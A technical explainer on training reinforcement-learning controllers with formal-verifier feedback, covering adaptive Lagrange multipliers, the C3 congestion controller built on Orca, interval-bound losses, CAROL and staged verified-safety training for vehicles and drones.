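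The three policies A, B and C show how the rule behaves. Assume that training always finds the best policy for the current multiplier, and let c be 1, η be 0.1 and μ start at zero. Policy A misses the requirement by 0.7, so μ rises by 0.07 per round, and after four rounds B becomes the best policy. B misses by 0.3, and after 13 more rounds μ passes two thirds and C replaces B. C has a score of exactly 1, so μ stops changing and training ends with the certified policy, without the engineer having to know any break-even point.

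This depends on some policy being able to achieve a perfect score. With c = 1, the multiplier μ can never fall because no policy can exceed the requirement, so low scores early in training raise it permanently. If the best achievable score is 0.99, μ grows for as long as training continues, and the task reward gradually stops mattering. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that keeps growing is often a useful sign that the constraint cannot be satisfied.

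Lowering c to 0.9 allows the multiplier μ to fall, but the learner then alternates between policies. μ rises until the learner switches to C, then falls slightly because C exceeds the requirement, and the learner switches back to B. From then on the rounds repeat in the order C, C, B. The average score is exactly 0.9, as the theory predicts, but no single policy has that score. If training stops on B, the final policy has a score of 0.7.

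In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues found the same behaviour in a very simple task. An agent moves between a middle room and two side rooms. It must spend at least a third of its time in each side room and as much of the rest as possible in the middle. Unless the reward weights on the three rooms are all equal, the best policy never meets both requirements. When they are equal, every policy earns the same total, so the reward doesn't favour policies that meet the requirements. An adaptive multiplier switches between policies and meets the requirements on average over time, but the policy left when it stops may not meet them. Their solution is to keep updating the multiplier after training and feed it to the policy as an extra input.

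That solution is awkward for certification because the verifier would have to treat the multiplier as another input and prove the property for every value it might take. A simpler precaution is to save the network whenever it meets the condition and keep the best saved version instead of the last one.

In practice, multipliers also overshoot because the policy takes time to respond. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, liken the standard rule to a controller that reacts only to the accumulated error. They add terms for the current error and its rate of change, which dampen the swings. Oscillation is still a problem, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller to reduce it, treating the two earlier rules as special cases.

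Spoor and colleagues tested how much adaptation helps in practice. For each of eight simulated robot tasks, they trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers, picked the best one for a given safety limit, and compared it with the standard adaptive rule and a damped version, using ten runs per setting. No method was consistently best. On one navigation task with a cost limit of 25, the best fixed multiplier gave an average cost of only 4.75, far stricter than necessary, while the adaptive rules averaged 19.9 and 23.4. On another task with the same limit, all three methods exceeded it on average. Runs varied so much that a method could meet the limit on average and still exceed it in a particular run. The experiments used costs measured in simulation and did not directly test verifier scores, but the multiplier works the same way for both. A property that must hold still needs the final check,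 whether the multiplier is fixed or adaptive.

### A worst case within an average

The verifier in *C3* treats only the delay as an interval, so the verifier reward covers the worst case over delays but only the average case over the other inputs.

Rare events are again a problem for those other inputs. Suppose heavy packet loss occurs in one step out of a thousand. If the controller scores 0 instead of 1 in those steps, its average score falls by 0.001. At λ = 0.25, breaking the rule during heavy loss therefore increases the total reward if it raises the average task reward by more than about 0.0003. A state that never occurs in training doesn't affect the total.

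The policy can also raise its average score by avoiding states where proofs are difficult. If it scores 0.9 under light loss and 0.5 under heavy loss, reducing heavy loss from 20 to 5 per cent of steps raises the average from 0.82 to 0.88, though the proofs have not improved in either situation. The change is probably welcome here, since heavy loss is also bad for the task.

Other ways of choosing states are less desirable. In the earlier congestion-window example, the same bounds on the network's output scored 0.6 when the previous window was 80 packets and 1 when it was 100. Under the long-delay rule, a controller could therefore raise its score by enlarging the window before the check, which tends to lengthen delays. The short-delay rule has the opposite effect because it forbids the window to shrink, but the objective doesn't ensure that the two effects cancel.

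### The missing gradient

Most algorithms assume that a reward depends on what happened in the environment, such as the state and the action. Yang and colleagues write the verifier reward in this form, but the verifier computes it by passing intervals through the network, so it also depends on the network's weights.

This changes the gradient, the direction in which training should adjust the weights. Write θ for the weights, p_θ(τ) for the probability of run τ under a policy that chooses actions with some randomness, and W_θ(τ) for the total (1 − λ)R(τ) + λV_θ(τ). The objective is the sum over all runs of p_θ(τ) times W_θ(τ). Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two terms:

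∇J(θ) = E[W_θ(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ)] + λE[∇V_θ(τ)].

The first term, which standard algorithms estimate, makes runs with high totals more likely. The second term adjusts the weights to raise the scores at the same states. A learner that receives the score as a plain number treats it as a constant and omits the second term.

In the small network from the previous section, lowering the two coefficients, 1 and 0.8, by the same amount raises the score from 0.556 towards 1 without changing any output. The policy behaves the same, so the probabilities of all runs are unchanged and the first term is zero in this direction. The incentive to make the network easier to verify comes entirely from the missing term, so the learner loses it.

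The omission also affects changes in behaviour. The score at a given step depends on the state and the weights, but not on the action the policy tries there. Every action therefore gets the same immediate score, so the first term can only favour actions that lead to states with higher scores later.

*C3* uses TD3, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward from a state and an action, and then adjusts the policy towards actions for which the critic predicts more reward. The critic doesn't take the policy's weights as input, so the policy update again omits their direct effect on the score. The critic may still learn a useful correlation, because its data come from many successive versions of the policy. If the versions that slowed down in long queues also had higher scores, the critic could learn to associate slowing down with a high score. Yang and colleagues report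 large improvements in certified behaviour, so some useful signal evidently reaches the policy, but their experiments compare whole controllers and don't show how the signal gets there.

The mathematics of rewards that depend on the weights is well established. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) adds the gradient of the reward to its estimate for this case, and cites work on such rewards going back to 1990. In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to language models that grade texts. Their reward depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the possible grades, and therefore on its weights.

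Zhang and colleagues also tested training without the extra term. When they started from a model already trained for grading, the correlation with the reference grades was 0.673 without the term, 0.679 with the term at one hundredth of its full weight, and 0.667 at full weight, so omitting it made little difference. This result may not carry over to a verifier reward, because a verifier score does not distinguish between actions at the same step. In their task, by contrast, the model first writes out its reasoning and the reward depends on that reasoning, so the first term can still separate good attempts from bad ones.

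If the score is differentiable, as it mostly is with interval bounds, engineers can restore the missing term by training on the bounds directly instead of passing the score to the learner as a number.

### Scores that go out of date

TD3 stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly. An ordinary task reward stays correct as the policy changes because it records what happened, such as how much data a sender delivered and with what delay. But a stored verifier score describes the network as it was when the verifier ran. After enough updates, the buffer may contain a score of 0.556 for a state where the current network would score 1, or a score of 1 for one where it fails.

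*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a policy gradient computed from an earlier policy's runs is biased, and algorithms such as TD3 avoid this by learning the value of individual actions instead of whole runs. That approach still relies on the reward for a stored action being correct, so it does not protect against an outdated score.

The direct remedy is to rerun the verifier whenever the learner reuses a stored step, but this can take a lot of computation. With five pieces for each of the two delay rules, one score in *C3* requires ten passes through the network, so a batch of 100 stored steps would require 1,000. Engineers can instead discard old steps sooner, or use an algorithm that trains only on fresh data, though they would then need to collect more of it.

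An adaptive weight is another source of outdated rewards, because a stored sum of the two rewards contains the old λ. Storing the task reward and the score separately solves this part of the problem. *SGPC* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for learners with a replay buffer, in which one critic predicts the task reward, another predicts the safety cost, and training combines their predictions using the current multiplier.

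The multiplier then depends on the second critic's accuracy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that the critic's prediction errors over replayed states were large enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies, so it adjusts the multiplier using costs measured in new episodes instead. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) compared methods on practical planning problems and found that two replay-based methods with adaptive multipliers performed less consistently than methods that train on fresh data. Both studies used ordinary safety costs, which remain accurate when stored, whereas a critic trained on verifier scores would have to predict a quantity that changes whenever the policy's weights do.

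## Verifier feedback in training an internet congestion controller

The weighted reward described in the previous section comes from a study of congestion control, the task of deciding how fast each computer on the internet sends its data. Yang and colleagues first published it as *C3*, with "formal certificates" in the title. The later version, *Canopy*, calls the method "property-driven learning" instead. All the figures below for the trained controllers come from *C3*.

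### Orca and its two failures

C3 builds on Orca, a neural network that corrects a conventional algorithm called Cubic. According to Xu, Ha and colleagues, in *RFC 9438*, the standard that defines it, Cubic is the default on Linux, Windows and Apple systems. Cubic sets the congestion window mainly by watching for lost packets. After a loss it cuts the window to 70 per cent of its size and remembers the old size, W_max. The window then grows as

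W(t) = C(t − K)³ + W_max,

where t is the time since the cut, C is a constant, and K is the time the window needs to get back to W_max. Growth is fast at first, almost stops near W_max, and speeds up again beyond it as Cubic looks for spare capacity. A queue loses no packets until it overflows, so Cubic tends to fill the buffers in routers and cause long delays.

At regular intervals, Orca's network receives a short history of measurements: throughput, packet loss, queueing delay, the number of acknowledgements, the time since the last report and the smoothed round-trip time. Its output *a* multiplies Cubic's window by 2²ᵃ, so Orca can cut the window to a quarter or raise it fourfold. The task reward is the throughput minus a penalty for packet loss, all divided by the delay. Any delay up to a fixed multiple of the minimum counts as the minimum, so a short queue doesn't lower the reward.

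Yang and colleagues tested Orca on artificial traces, which are scripts of how a link's capacity changes over time. On one trace, Orca performed reasonably well until they added random errors of up to 5 per cent to the measured delay. It then kept a small window even when the delay was short, and left much of the link unused. On another trace, with no added noise, Cubic calculated a window of more than 100 packets about 17 seconds into the run, and Orca cut it to fewer than 50, which requires an output *a* below −0.5. Orca's sending rate then stayed low for a long time. The researchers blame inputs that did not appear in Orca's training.

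C3's robustness property addresses the first failure, and its congestion property, which has rules for long and short delays, addresses the second. The robustness property is strict, because the 1 per cent change it allows in the window corresponds to a change of only about 0.007 in *a*. Yang and colleagues trained a separate controller for each property, so neither had to learn both.

### Training and test conditions

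Orca learns with TD3. Because the policy is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly, it tends to find actions whose value the critic overestimates. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3 to limit this problem. TD3 trains two critics, uses the lower of their two estimates, and updates the policy less often than the critics. Yang and colleagues kept Orca's algorithm and added the verifier reward with a weight λ of 0.25. The verifier used interval bound propagation and split the delay range into five pieces. The policy has two hidden layers of 256 units each.

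Training ran 256 copies of the controller in parallel, each on its own emulated link. Bandwidths ranged from 6 to 192 megabits per second across the links but stayed constant on each one, and minimum round-trip times ranged from 4 to 400 milliseconds. Each buffer could hold twice the link's bandwidth-delay product, which is the amount of data in transit when the link is full, calculated as bandwidth multiplied by round-trip time. For a link of 48 megabits per second and 50 milliseconds, the product is 300 kilobytes, so the buffer holds 600 kilobytes.

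The test conditions were much less steady. The tests used 18 artificial traces with sudden, frequent changes in capacity and four real traces, including recordings from commercial mobile networks. Buffers ranged from one to five times the bandwidth-delay product, and each controller ran five times on every trace. Yang and colleagues retrained Orca and used its best saved version. For C3, they used the best-performing combination of λ and number of pieces, so both controllers benefited from some selection.

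### How much the verifier could certify

During the tests, the verifier checked the controller at every time step, with the delay range cut into 50 equal pieces. Yang and colleagues report two measures. The share of pieces certified is the fraction of the 50 pieces with a complete proof, averaged over the steps of a trace. The share of steps fully certified is the fraction of steps at which all 50 pieces have a complete proof. Unlike the score used in training, neither measure gives credit for partial overlap.

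| Congestion property | Pieces, C3 | Pieces, Orca | Full steps, C3 | Full steps, C3 relative to Orca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long delay | 0.54–0.69 | 0.24–0.44 | 0.50–0.66 | 2.2–3.6 times |
| Short delay | 0.67–0.75 | 0.14–0.43 | 0.62–0.71 | 1.8–6.5 times |

The ranges cover artificial and real traces with shallow and deep buffers. The largest ratio, 6.5, comes from real traces with deep buffers. For C3, the verifier proved the robustness property on 68% of the pieces with artificial traces and up to 81% with real ones. It fully certified between 44% and 70% of C3's steps, compared with less than 5% of Orca's.

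A network that ignored the delay would be a useful baseline for the congestion property. Its output would be the same for every delay, so the verifier would compute a single new window at each step. If this window were larger than the last, all 50 pieces would pass the short-delay rule and fail the long-delay rule. If it were smaller, the results would be reversed. The shares of pieces passing each rule would therefore add up to 1, or slightly more if the window sometimes stayed the same.

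C3's two shares add up to at least 1.21, so at some steps it provably obeys both rules over part of their ranges. Orca's add up to at most 0.87, which is lower than the total for a controller that ignores delay. Either Orca often responds to delay in the wrong direction, or the bounds on its response are too wide to prove that it obeys the rules.

For the congestion property, C3's share of pieces proved is close to its share of steps fully proved, so most steps have proofs for either all of their pieces or very few. The highest long-delay figures are 0.69 of pieces and 0.66 of steps. If both come from the same traces, the steps without a full proof have proofs for only about 9 per cent of their pieces on average. One likely reason is that the previous window and Cubic's proposal affect all 50 pieces. The same calculation for the robustness property gives roughly 40 per cent, perhaps because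 pieces with small measurement errors pass while those with large errors fail.

### Delay, use of the link and noise

A higher certified share can come from tighter bounds as well as from better behaviour, so it is important to measure the controllers while they run. Yang and colleagues report the 95th-percentile delay, which only the slowest 5 per cent of measurements exceed. With shallow buffers, equal to the bandwidth-delay product, C3's delay was 7 to 38 per cent shorter than Orca's. C3 also used 0.1 to 5 per cent more of the available bandwidth and lost 18 per cent fewer packets on artificial traces and 30 per cent fewer on real ones. With buffers five times as large, its delay was 29 to 78 per cent shorter than Orca's.

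However, C3 used 7.5 per cent less of the bandwidth than Orca when buffers were deep and bandwidth was highly variable. Yang and colleagues explain that the short-delay rule applies only once the queue has drained below its threshold, so C3 reacts late when more capacity becomes available.

C3 also compared well with conventional algorithms. Its 95th-percentile delays were 13 to 47 per cent shorter than Cubic's with shallow buffers and 57 to 84 per cent shorter with deep ones. It used 2 to 7 per cent more bandwidth than Vegas, which slows down when delays grow. In three of the four combinations of trace type and buffer size, its delays were 12 to 37 per cent shorter than those of BBR, which estimates both bandwidth and delay, but it used 2 to 8 per cent less bandwidth.

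Yang and colleagues note that the congestion property resembles the principle behind Vegas. Some of the shorter delays may therefore come from rewarding a sensible rule rather than from proving that the controller follows it. The study has no comparison with a controller that receives an ordinary penalty for breaking the same rule in the states it actually encounters, so it can't separate the benefit of the rule from the benefit of checking it over a whole range of states.

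The robustness test added random errors of up to 5 per cent to both controllers' delay measurements. Orca's use of the link fell by as much as 18 per cent, and C3's by at most 2 per cent. C3 still used 95 per cent of the bandwidth on average. On some traces the noise helped Orca, because it was already making poor decisions and the errors happened to improve them. Random errors are a milder test than the worst case that a certificate covers, but this result does not depend on the bounds, so it shows that C3's actual behaviour is steadier.

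### The score fell as the task reward rose

Yang and colleagues also tracked both rewards during training on the congestion property. When Orca trained on the task reward alone, its task reward rose as expected but its satisfaction score fell. With the verifier reward added, C3 reached a higher satisfaction score without losing much task reward.

They conclude that Orca's learner was raising the task reward in ways that made the property less likely to hold. This is plausible, since the task reward depends only on states that occur in training and doesn't penalise short queues. A controller can get a higher reward by improving in common situations even if its responses in other situations get worse.

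The bounds may also account for part of the fall. At each step, a network whose output does not depend on the delay satisfies one rule and violates the other, so it scores at least 0.5. An untrained network may start near that level if it responds only weakly to delay. Training then strengthens its response, which widens the range of outputs over each delay band. Unless the whole range lies on the permitted side, the network loses some of the score it got for barely responding. The score could therefore fall even as the controller improved in ordinary conditions. A more precise check of networks saved at different stages of training would help to separate the two explanations.

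In either case, longer training on the task reward is unlikely to solve the problem. If an engineer picks the network with the highest task reward and verifies it only at the end, that network may also be harder to certify than its predecessors.

Experiments with Aurora, another learned congestion controller, show that networks with similar task rewards can learn different rules and so behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained several Aurora networks on the same data until they earned similar average rewards. They then searched for inputs on which each network failed to slow down although packets were leaving the sender faster than they arrived. Some networks failed only when this mismatch had recently varied by a factor of at least two. Whether others failed depended on the size of the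 mismatch.

### The weight, the number of pieces and the cost

A larger verifier weight (λ) made C3 more cautious. Compared with a weight of 0.25, a weight of 0.5 reduced delays by 32 per cent and link use by 8.2 per cent. At 0.75 the reductions were 42 and 10.1 per cent, so most of each had already occurred at 0.5.

The number of pieces had a similar effect. With a single piece, the bounds were so loose that the 95th-percentile delay was 1.88 times as long. Ten pieces shortened delays by 27 per cent compared with five, but again the controller used less of the bandwidth. An engineer who changes the number of pieces to get tighter bounds may therefore need to adjust λ as well. The single-piece result also suggests that the verifier reward needs reasonably tight bounds to work, even when the rule and its weight stay the same.

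More pieces also slow training down. Yang and colleagues measured the following rates, from which the other columns follow:

| Verifier setting | Epochs per second | Time per epoch | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier (Orca) | 29.6 | 34 ms | – |
| 1 piece | 17.7 | 56 ms | 1.7 times |
| 5 pieces | 6.2 | 161 ms | 4.8 times |
| 10 pieces | 3.4 | 294 ms | 8.7 times |

The verifier checks each piece twice, once for long delays and once for short ones, and each check adds 11 to 13 milliseconds. The extra time therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of pieces. At these rates, one Orca training round of 50,000 epochs would take about 28 minutes without a verifier and two and a quarter hours with five pieces. Since the pieces do not depend on one another, checking them in parallel could probably reduce the difference.

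This cost applies only to training. The finished controller needs no verifier to choose its window, so it runs as fast as Orca.

### Partial proofs

Training in *C3* did not produce fully certified controllers, although the paper's introduction describes the output as a controller together with a proof that it satisfies its properties. Under the congestion property, 31 to 46 per cent of the pieces had no proof for long delays, and 25 to 33 per cent had none for short delays. Yang and colleagues say that full certification is improbable in practice, because training rarely finds the best possible network and their objective only approximates the original requirement.

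They also describe the certified pieces as a substantial fraction of the input space, but the pieces divide only the delay range, with every other measurement fixed at its observed value. A share of 0.7 therefore means that, on average, the verifier proved the rule for 70 per cent of the delay range in the situations that occurred during the tests.

Because interval bounds can be too loose, the long-delay figures show only that C3 breaks the rule somewhere in at most 31 to 46 per cent of the pieces, and the true share could be much lower. Orca may also behave correctly in many of its unproved pieces, which make up 56 to 76 per cent of the total. Only C3's training rewarded it for becoming easier to bound, so the difference in certified shares may exaggerate the difference in behaviour. Yang and colleagues suggest using tighter bounds, or spending more of the verifier's time on the pieces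 most likely to cause trouble.

### Proofs about single steps

The congestion property covers one decision at a time, and both of its rules permit a change of zero. Even a controller proven to satisfy the property in every case could therefore leave a queue full, or keep its window at 50 packets on an almost empty link. To rule this out without forcing a change at every step, a property would have to require the controller to change its window eventually. C3 does not support such properties because they depend on how the network responds to each decision, and the verifier would need a model of that response.

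Amir and colleagues proved properties of this kind for Aurora after it had finished training. One requires the controller to slow down eventually if network conditions stay poor. The verifier searches for k consecutive steps, starting from any state, in which conditions are poor and the controller never slows down. If no such sequence exists, the controller must slow down at least once in every k consecutive steps of poor conditions. The search is easier because each input contains the last ten sets of measurements, so consecutive inputs have nine sets in common.

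The proof succeeded with k = 5 and took about four and a half hours. A matching proof that Aurora eventually speeds up in excellent conditions needed only k = 2 and took a few seconds. Yet Aurora fails the one-step version of that requirement because it sometimes slows down before it speeds up. A one-step check can therefore reject a controller that recovers a moment later, and it can also accept one that never recovers.

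The computation needed for such proofs is an obstacle to using them as feedback during training. C3's policy is larger than Aurora, with 512 hidden units in two layers rather than 48 in one, and its weights change throughout training.

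## Using the verifier's bounds as a training loss

The learner in *C3* received each satisfaction score as a plain number and had to discover by trial which changes to the policy raised it. The main alternative is to calculate those changes. Interval bound propagation uses only multiplication, addition and simple functions such as ReLUs, so the bounds are differentiable functions of the policy's weights, except at a few points where the slope changes abruptly, which training software handles routinely. The same software can therefore compute how each weight affects each bound. Adding the bounds to the loss, the quantity that training reduces, restores the gradient term that a plain verifier reward omits and lets engineers adjust the weights directly towards values that make a proof possible.

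### Penalising wide bounds or a missing proof

The small network used earlier to explain the satisfaction score shows how such a loss works. Write it as

y = u·ReLU(x) − v·ReLU(x), with u = 1 and v = 0.8,

where x lies between 0 and 1 and the property is y ≥ 0. The output is 0.2x, so the property holds, but the interval bounds are −v and u, or −0.8 and 1, and the proof fails.

One possible loss is the width of the bounds, u + v. Its gradient is 1 for both weights, so training lowers them at the same rate. Once both have fallen by 0.8, the output is still 0.2x, but the bounds are 0 and 0.2, and the proof succeeds. Another loss is how far the lower bound is below zero, which is v. Training on this loss lowers v to zero without changing u, then stops because the proof succeeds. But the network now computes y = x, so its outputs are five times as large as before.

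A width loss is convenient because it needs an input set but no property. However, it keeps penalizing width after the proof has succeeded. If training continued, u would shrink to zero too, and the network would output 0 for every input. The task reward has to prevent this.

*BernBRS* (2026) adds a width loss to the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO to train HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. At each update, the method draws a small box around every observation in the batch, passes the boxes through the policy by interval bound propagation, and penalises the width of the resulting action intervals. This requires no model of the robot or its surroundings. The trained policy averaged a return of 4,339 over ten fresh episodes, so the penalty had not reduced it to a constant output. That figure comes from one training run, after a nineteen-run sweep to choose the learning rate and penalty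 weight.

Losses of this kind are standard in research on image classifiers, where every recent leading method relies on interval bound propagation, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the idea to the critic. It uses zonotopes, slanted boxes that preserve some of the links between values that intervals lose. The method passes them through the policy and the critic, and the loss pulls every point in the critic's output set towards the target value.

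### When a loss works better than a reward

A training loss needs a verifier whose output changes gradually with the weights. Interval bounds do, and Li and colleagues note that the linear bounds in α,β-CROWN are also fully differentiable. An exact solver's yes-or-no verdict and a count of the proven pieces do not change gradually, but either can be used as a reward because the learner needs only a number.

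A loss computed from the verifier's bounds always reflects the current network, because training recomputes the bounds at each update instead of reading old scores from a replay buffer. Engineers can also apply the loss to any states they choose, including states the policy never visits.

A loss for a property of a single decision doesn't need a model of the environment. In *C3*, for example, the previous window and Cubic's suggestion are known at each step, and the formula that turns the network's output into a new window is differentiable, so the same congestion rules could have been used as a loss.

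Checking properties that span several steps requires a model of the environment. The model has to be a formula or a neural network, because an ordinary simulator takes one state and one action at a time and cannot process intervals. A verifier reward for many steps would need such a model too, but a loss also requires the model to be differentiable.

The size of the policy is another limit. Robots that act on camera images use large vision networks, and Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, consider it intractable to pass sets through the whole system because the bounds loosen at every layer. They freeze the vision network and pass sets only through the small policy network that follows it. They choose the size of these sets by measuring how much camera shifts change the vision network's output on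 180 held-out states. An adaptive multiplier penalises action ranges wider than a target. This made the robot's actions less sensitive to camera shifts without harming its performance, although the policy learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. The final guarantee is statistical because it depends on the sampled camera positions.

### Bounding the return of a whole run

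CAROL, the 2023 method by Yang and colleagues mentioned earlier for protecting a policy's return against distorted observations, learns the missing model during training. An adversary can change each observed number by up to a fixed amount, but the real state stays the same. Training repeats these steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a second neural network learns from the recorded steps to predict the next state and the reward.
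2. Starting from a sampled state, CAROL runs the policy inside this learned model and adds up the rewards. The sum is the nominal return.
3. CAROL then repeats the run with intervals. It puts an interval around each observed number, wide enough to cover every permitted distortion, and passes the intervals through the policy to bound the action. The learned model turns these into intervals for the reward and the next state, which CAROL widens to allow for the model's own errors.
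4. The lower ends of the reward intervals add up to a lower bound on the return.
5. The loss is the usual policy loss plus a multiplier times (gap − Δ), where the gap is the nominal return minus the lower bound and Δ is the tolerated gap.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a two-step task. The state starts at 1, and the policy's action equals the observed state. The reward is the state plus the action, and the next state is the same sum plus random noise that averages to zero. The adversary can shift each observation by up to 0.5.

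| | No distortion | Distortion up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First state | 1 | 1 |
| First observation and action | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| First reward | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Second state | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Second observation and action | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Second reward | 4 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| Return | 6 | 4 to 8 |

The lower bound is exact here because an adversary who lowers both observations by 0.5 reduces the return to 4. The gap is 2. If the learned model's prediction of the second state could also be wrong by 0.1, that state would lie between 1.4 and 2.6, and the lower bound on the return would fall to 3.8.

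A smaller gap does not always mean a better worst case. If the policy's action were only half the observed state, the gap would shrink to 0.875, but the nominal return would fall to 3.75 and the lower bound to 2.875. A policy that always took the action 1 would earn 5, and one that always took the action 0 would earn only 2. Both have a gap of zero because they ignore their observations and earn the same return whatever the adversary does. CAROL relies on the usual policy loss to favour the better one.

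Although CAROL certifies returns over many steps, its training intervals cover only one step. In the example, separate one-step checks from states 1 and 2 would each give a gap of 0.5. Their sum is only half of the two-step gap because they leave out the effect of the first action on the second state.

### Results on simulated robots

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated robots. They compared it with MBPO, the algorithm CAROL builds on, and with SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, which use one-step bounds in the loss without a model of the environment. The table gives average returns with undistorted observations and under an attack that distorts them to disrupt the policy's actions.

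| Robot | MBPO, no attack | MBPO, attack | CAROL, no attack | CAROL, attack | Better of SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 | 2,874 | 3,290 | 3,201 | 3,214 |
| Ant | 4,052 | 406 | 5,697 | 5,362 | 5,327 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 | 2,315 | 5,822 | 3,962 | 3,410 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 | 3,617 | 3,784 | 3,774 | 4,444 |

CAROL made the largest difference on Ant, where the attack reduced MBPO's return by 90 per cent. On HalfCheetah, CAROL's return was about a quarter lower than MBPO's without an attack, and it varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2,402. Under attack, the one-step methods did about as well as CAROL on Hopper and Ant, and SA-PPO did better on Walker2d. CAROL's advantage was clearer in the certified lower bounds, which were consistently higher than those of the other methods.

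The main certified results cover distortions 13 to 19 times smaller than those used in training. Training used a distortion of 0.075 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.05 for the other two robots, while these results use 1/255, or about 0.004. Even at this level, the lower bound was no longer useful at a horizon of 10 steps for Ant and 20 for HalfCheetah, while a full episode lasts 1,000 steps. CAROL's training also took about twice as long per step as MBPO's.

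### Why bounds loosen over long horizons

Intervals can grow quickly even when a controller works well. Suppose a state x lies in [−1, 1] and the controller applies the correction −0.5x, so each step halves the state. Interval arithmetic treats the state and the correction as unrelated, so it adds [−0.5, 0.5] to [−1, 1] and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps the true state is within 0.001 of zero, but the computed bounds are about −58 and 58.

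Errors in the learned model add to this. Yang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true worst-case return is no lower than

R̂ − √(Var/(δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ)·C,

where R̂ is the average lower bound over N sampled runs, Var is the variance of those bounds, and T is the number of steps. The model's error stays within the allowed margin at each step with probability at least 1 − δ_E. The experiments set this probability at 0.9, so the guaranteed chance that the margin holds throughout a run is 35 per cent for 10 steps and 12 per cent for 20. The quantity C also grows with the horizon, and does so exponentially if the policy and the model together amplify small differences from one step to the next. The certified returns in the experiments are R̂ itself, without the two deductions.

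When Yang and colleagues assumed a perfect model, the lower bounds rose but the overall pattern changed little. Loose intervals, as well as model error, therefore seem to limit the horizon. This limit remained even though Yang and colleagues used a more precise verifier for the certificates than for training.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) uses sampling instead of passing intervals from step to step. The method runs a policy many times with random noise and computes a lower bound on a risk-averse measure of its return. The bound holds with high probability, but it applies to a version of the policy smoothed by noise.

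### Lengthening the horizon in stages

A loss over a long horizon is hard to use early in training, when the bounds are so wide that they overlap almost everything. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) therefore increase the horizon one step at a time in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*. They want a vehicle or drone to stay out of unsafe states for K steps from every starting state in a chosen region, and assume a known ReLU network describes how it moves.

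Training begins with a policy from an existing safe reinforcement-learning method and divides the starting region into cells. In stage k, α,β-CROWN bounds the state after k steps from each cell. If the bounds overlap an unsafe region, training continues with a penalty on the overlap until every cell passes or the stage reaches its limit on attempts. For an obstacle between positions 2 and 3, and bounds l and u on the vehicle's position, the penalty is

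max(u − 2, 0) × max(3 − l, 0).

Bounds of 1 and 2.4 give a penalty of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The penalty reaches zero once the whole interval lies on one side of the obstacle.

Later stages could undo earlier progress, since a change that makes step 30 safe may make step 12 unsafe. Wu and colleagues therefore store the cells that came close to an unsafe region at each stage and keep them in the loss. They also rescale the penalty's weight as the penalty shrinks, so that the policy loss does not overwhelm it.

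The computation grows with the horizon, because a 20-step check passes through the policy and the model 20 times. To limit this, Wu and colleagues divide the horizon into blocks, use the bounds from one block as the input to the next, and compute gradients only through the last block. For the lane-following task, this cut the time for 20 training epochs with a 20-step horizon from 185.5 to 24.8 seconds.

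Some cells may still lack a proof at the end. Wu and colleagues group these cells by type of violation and train a separate controller for each group. The vehicle then selects a controller based on its starting state. With a single controller, the proofs covered 97.6 and 96.9 per cent of the starting region in the two 2D drone tasks but only 74.7 per cent in the 3D task. With the extra controllers, every cell had a proof.

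| Task | Verified steps | Best other method | Average reward | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Vehicle, moving obstacles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D drone, fixed obstacles | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The five comparison methods penalise unsafe behaviour but do not train for verification, so looser bounds may account for part of their shorter horizons. The new controllers also did better in tests from 10 million sampled starts, staying safe for all 500 steps of an episode in every task. In the 3D drone task, the safest comparison method failed from nearly 12 per cent of starts. The benefit was much smaller in lane following, where all five comparison methods were safe from at least 99.9 per cent of starts and the best of them earned far more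 reward than the new controller.

Each step of the drone tasks lasts 0.02 seconds, so the proofs cover only one second of flight in 2D and 0.3 seconds in 3D. They apply to the networks that approximate the drone's motion, not directly to a real drone, and these networks have two layers of only 6 to 16 units.

### Training on the bounds alone

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, leave out the task reward and train entirely on the bounds. At each update, the verifier CROWN computes a box for each time step that contains every state the vehicle could be in. The loss penalises boxes that are far from the goal, overlap an obstacle or are too large. Because the policy learns from these boxes instead of by exploration, the method suits tasks that engineers can describe as regions to reach or avoid. It also needs a formula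 for the vehicle's motion.

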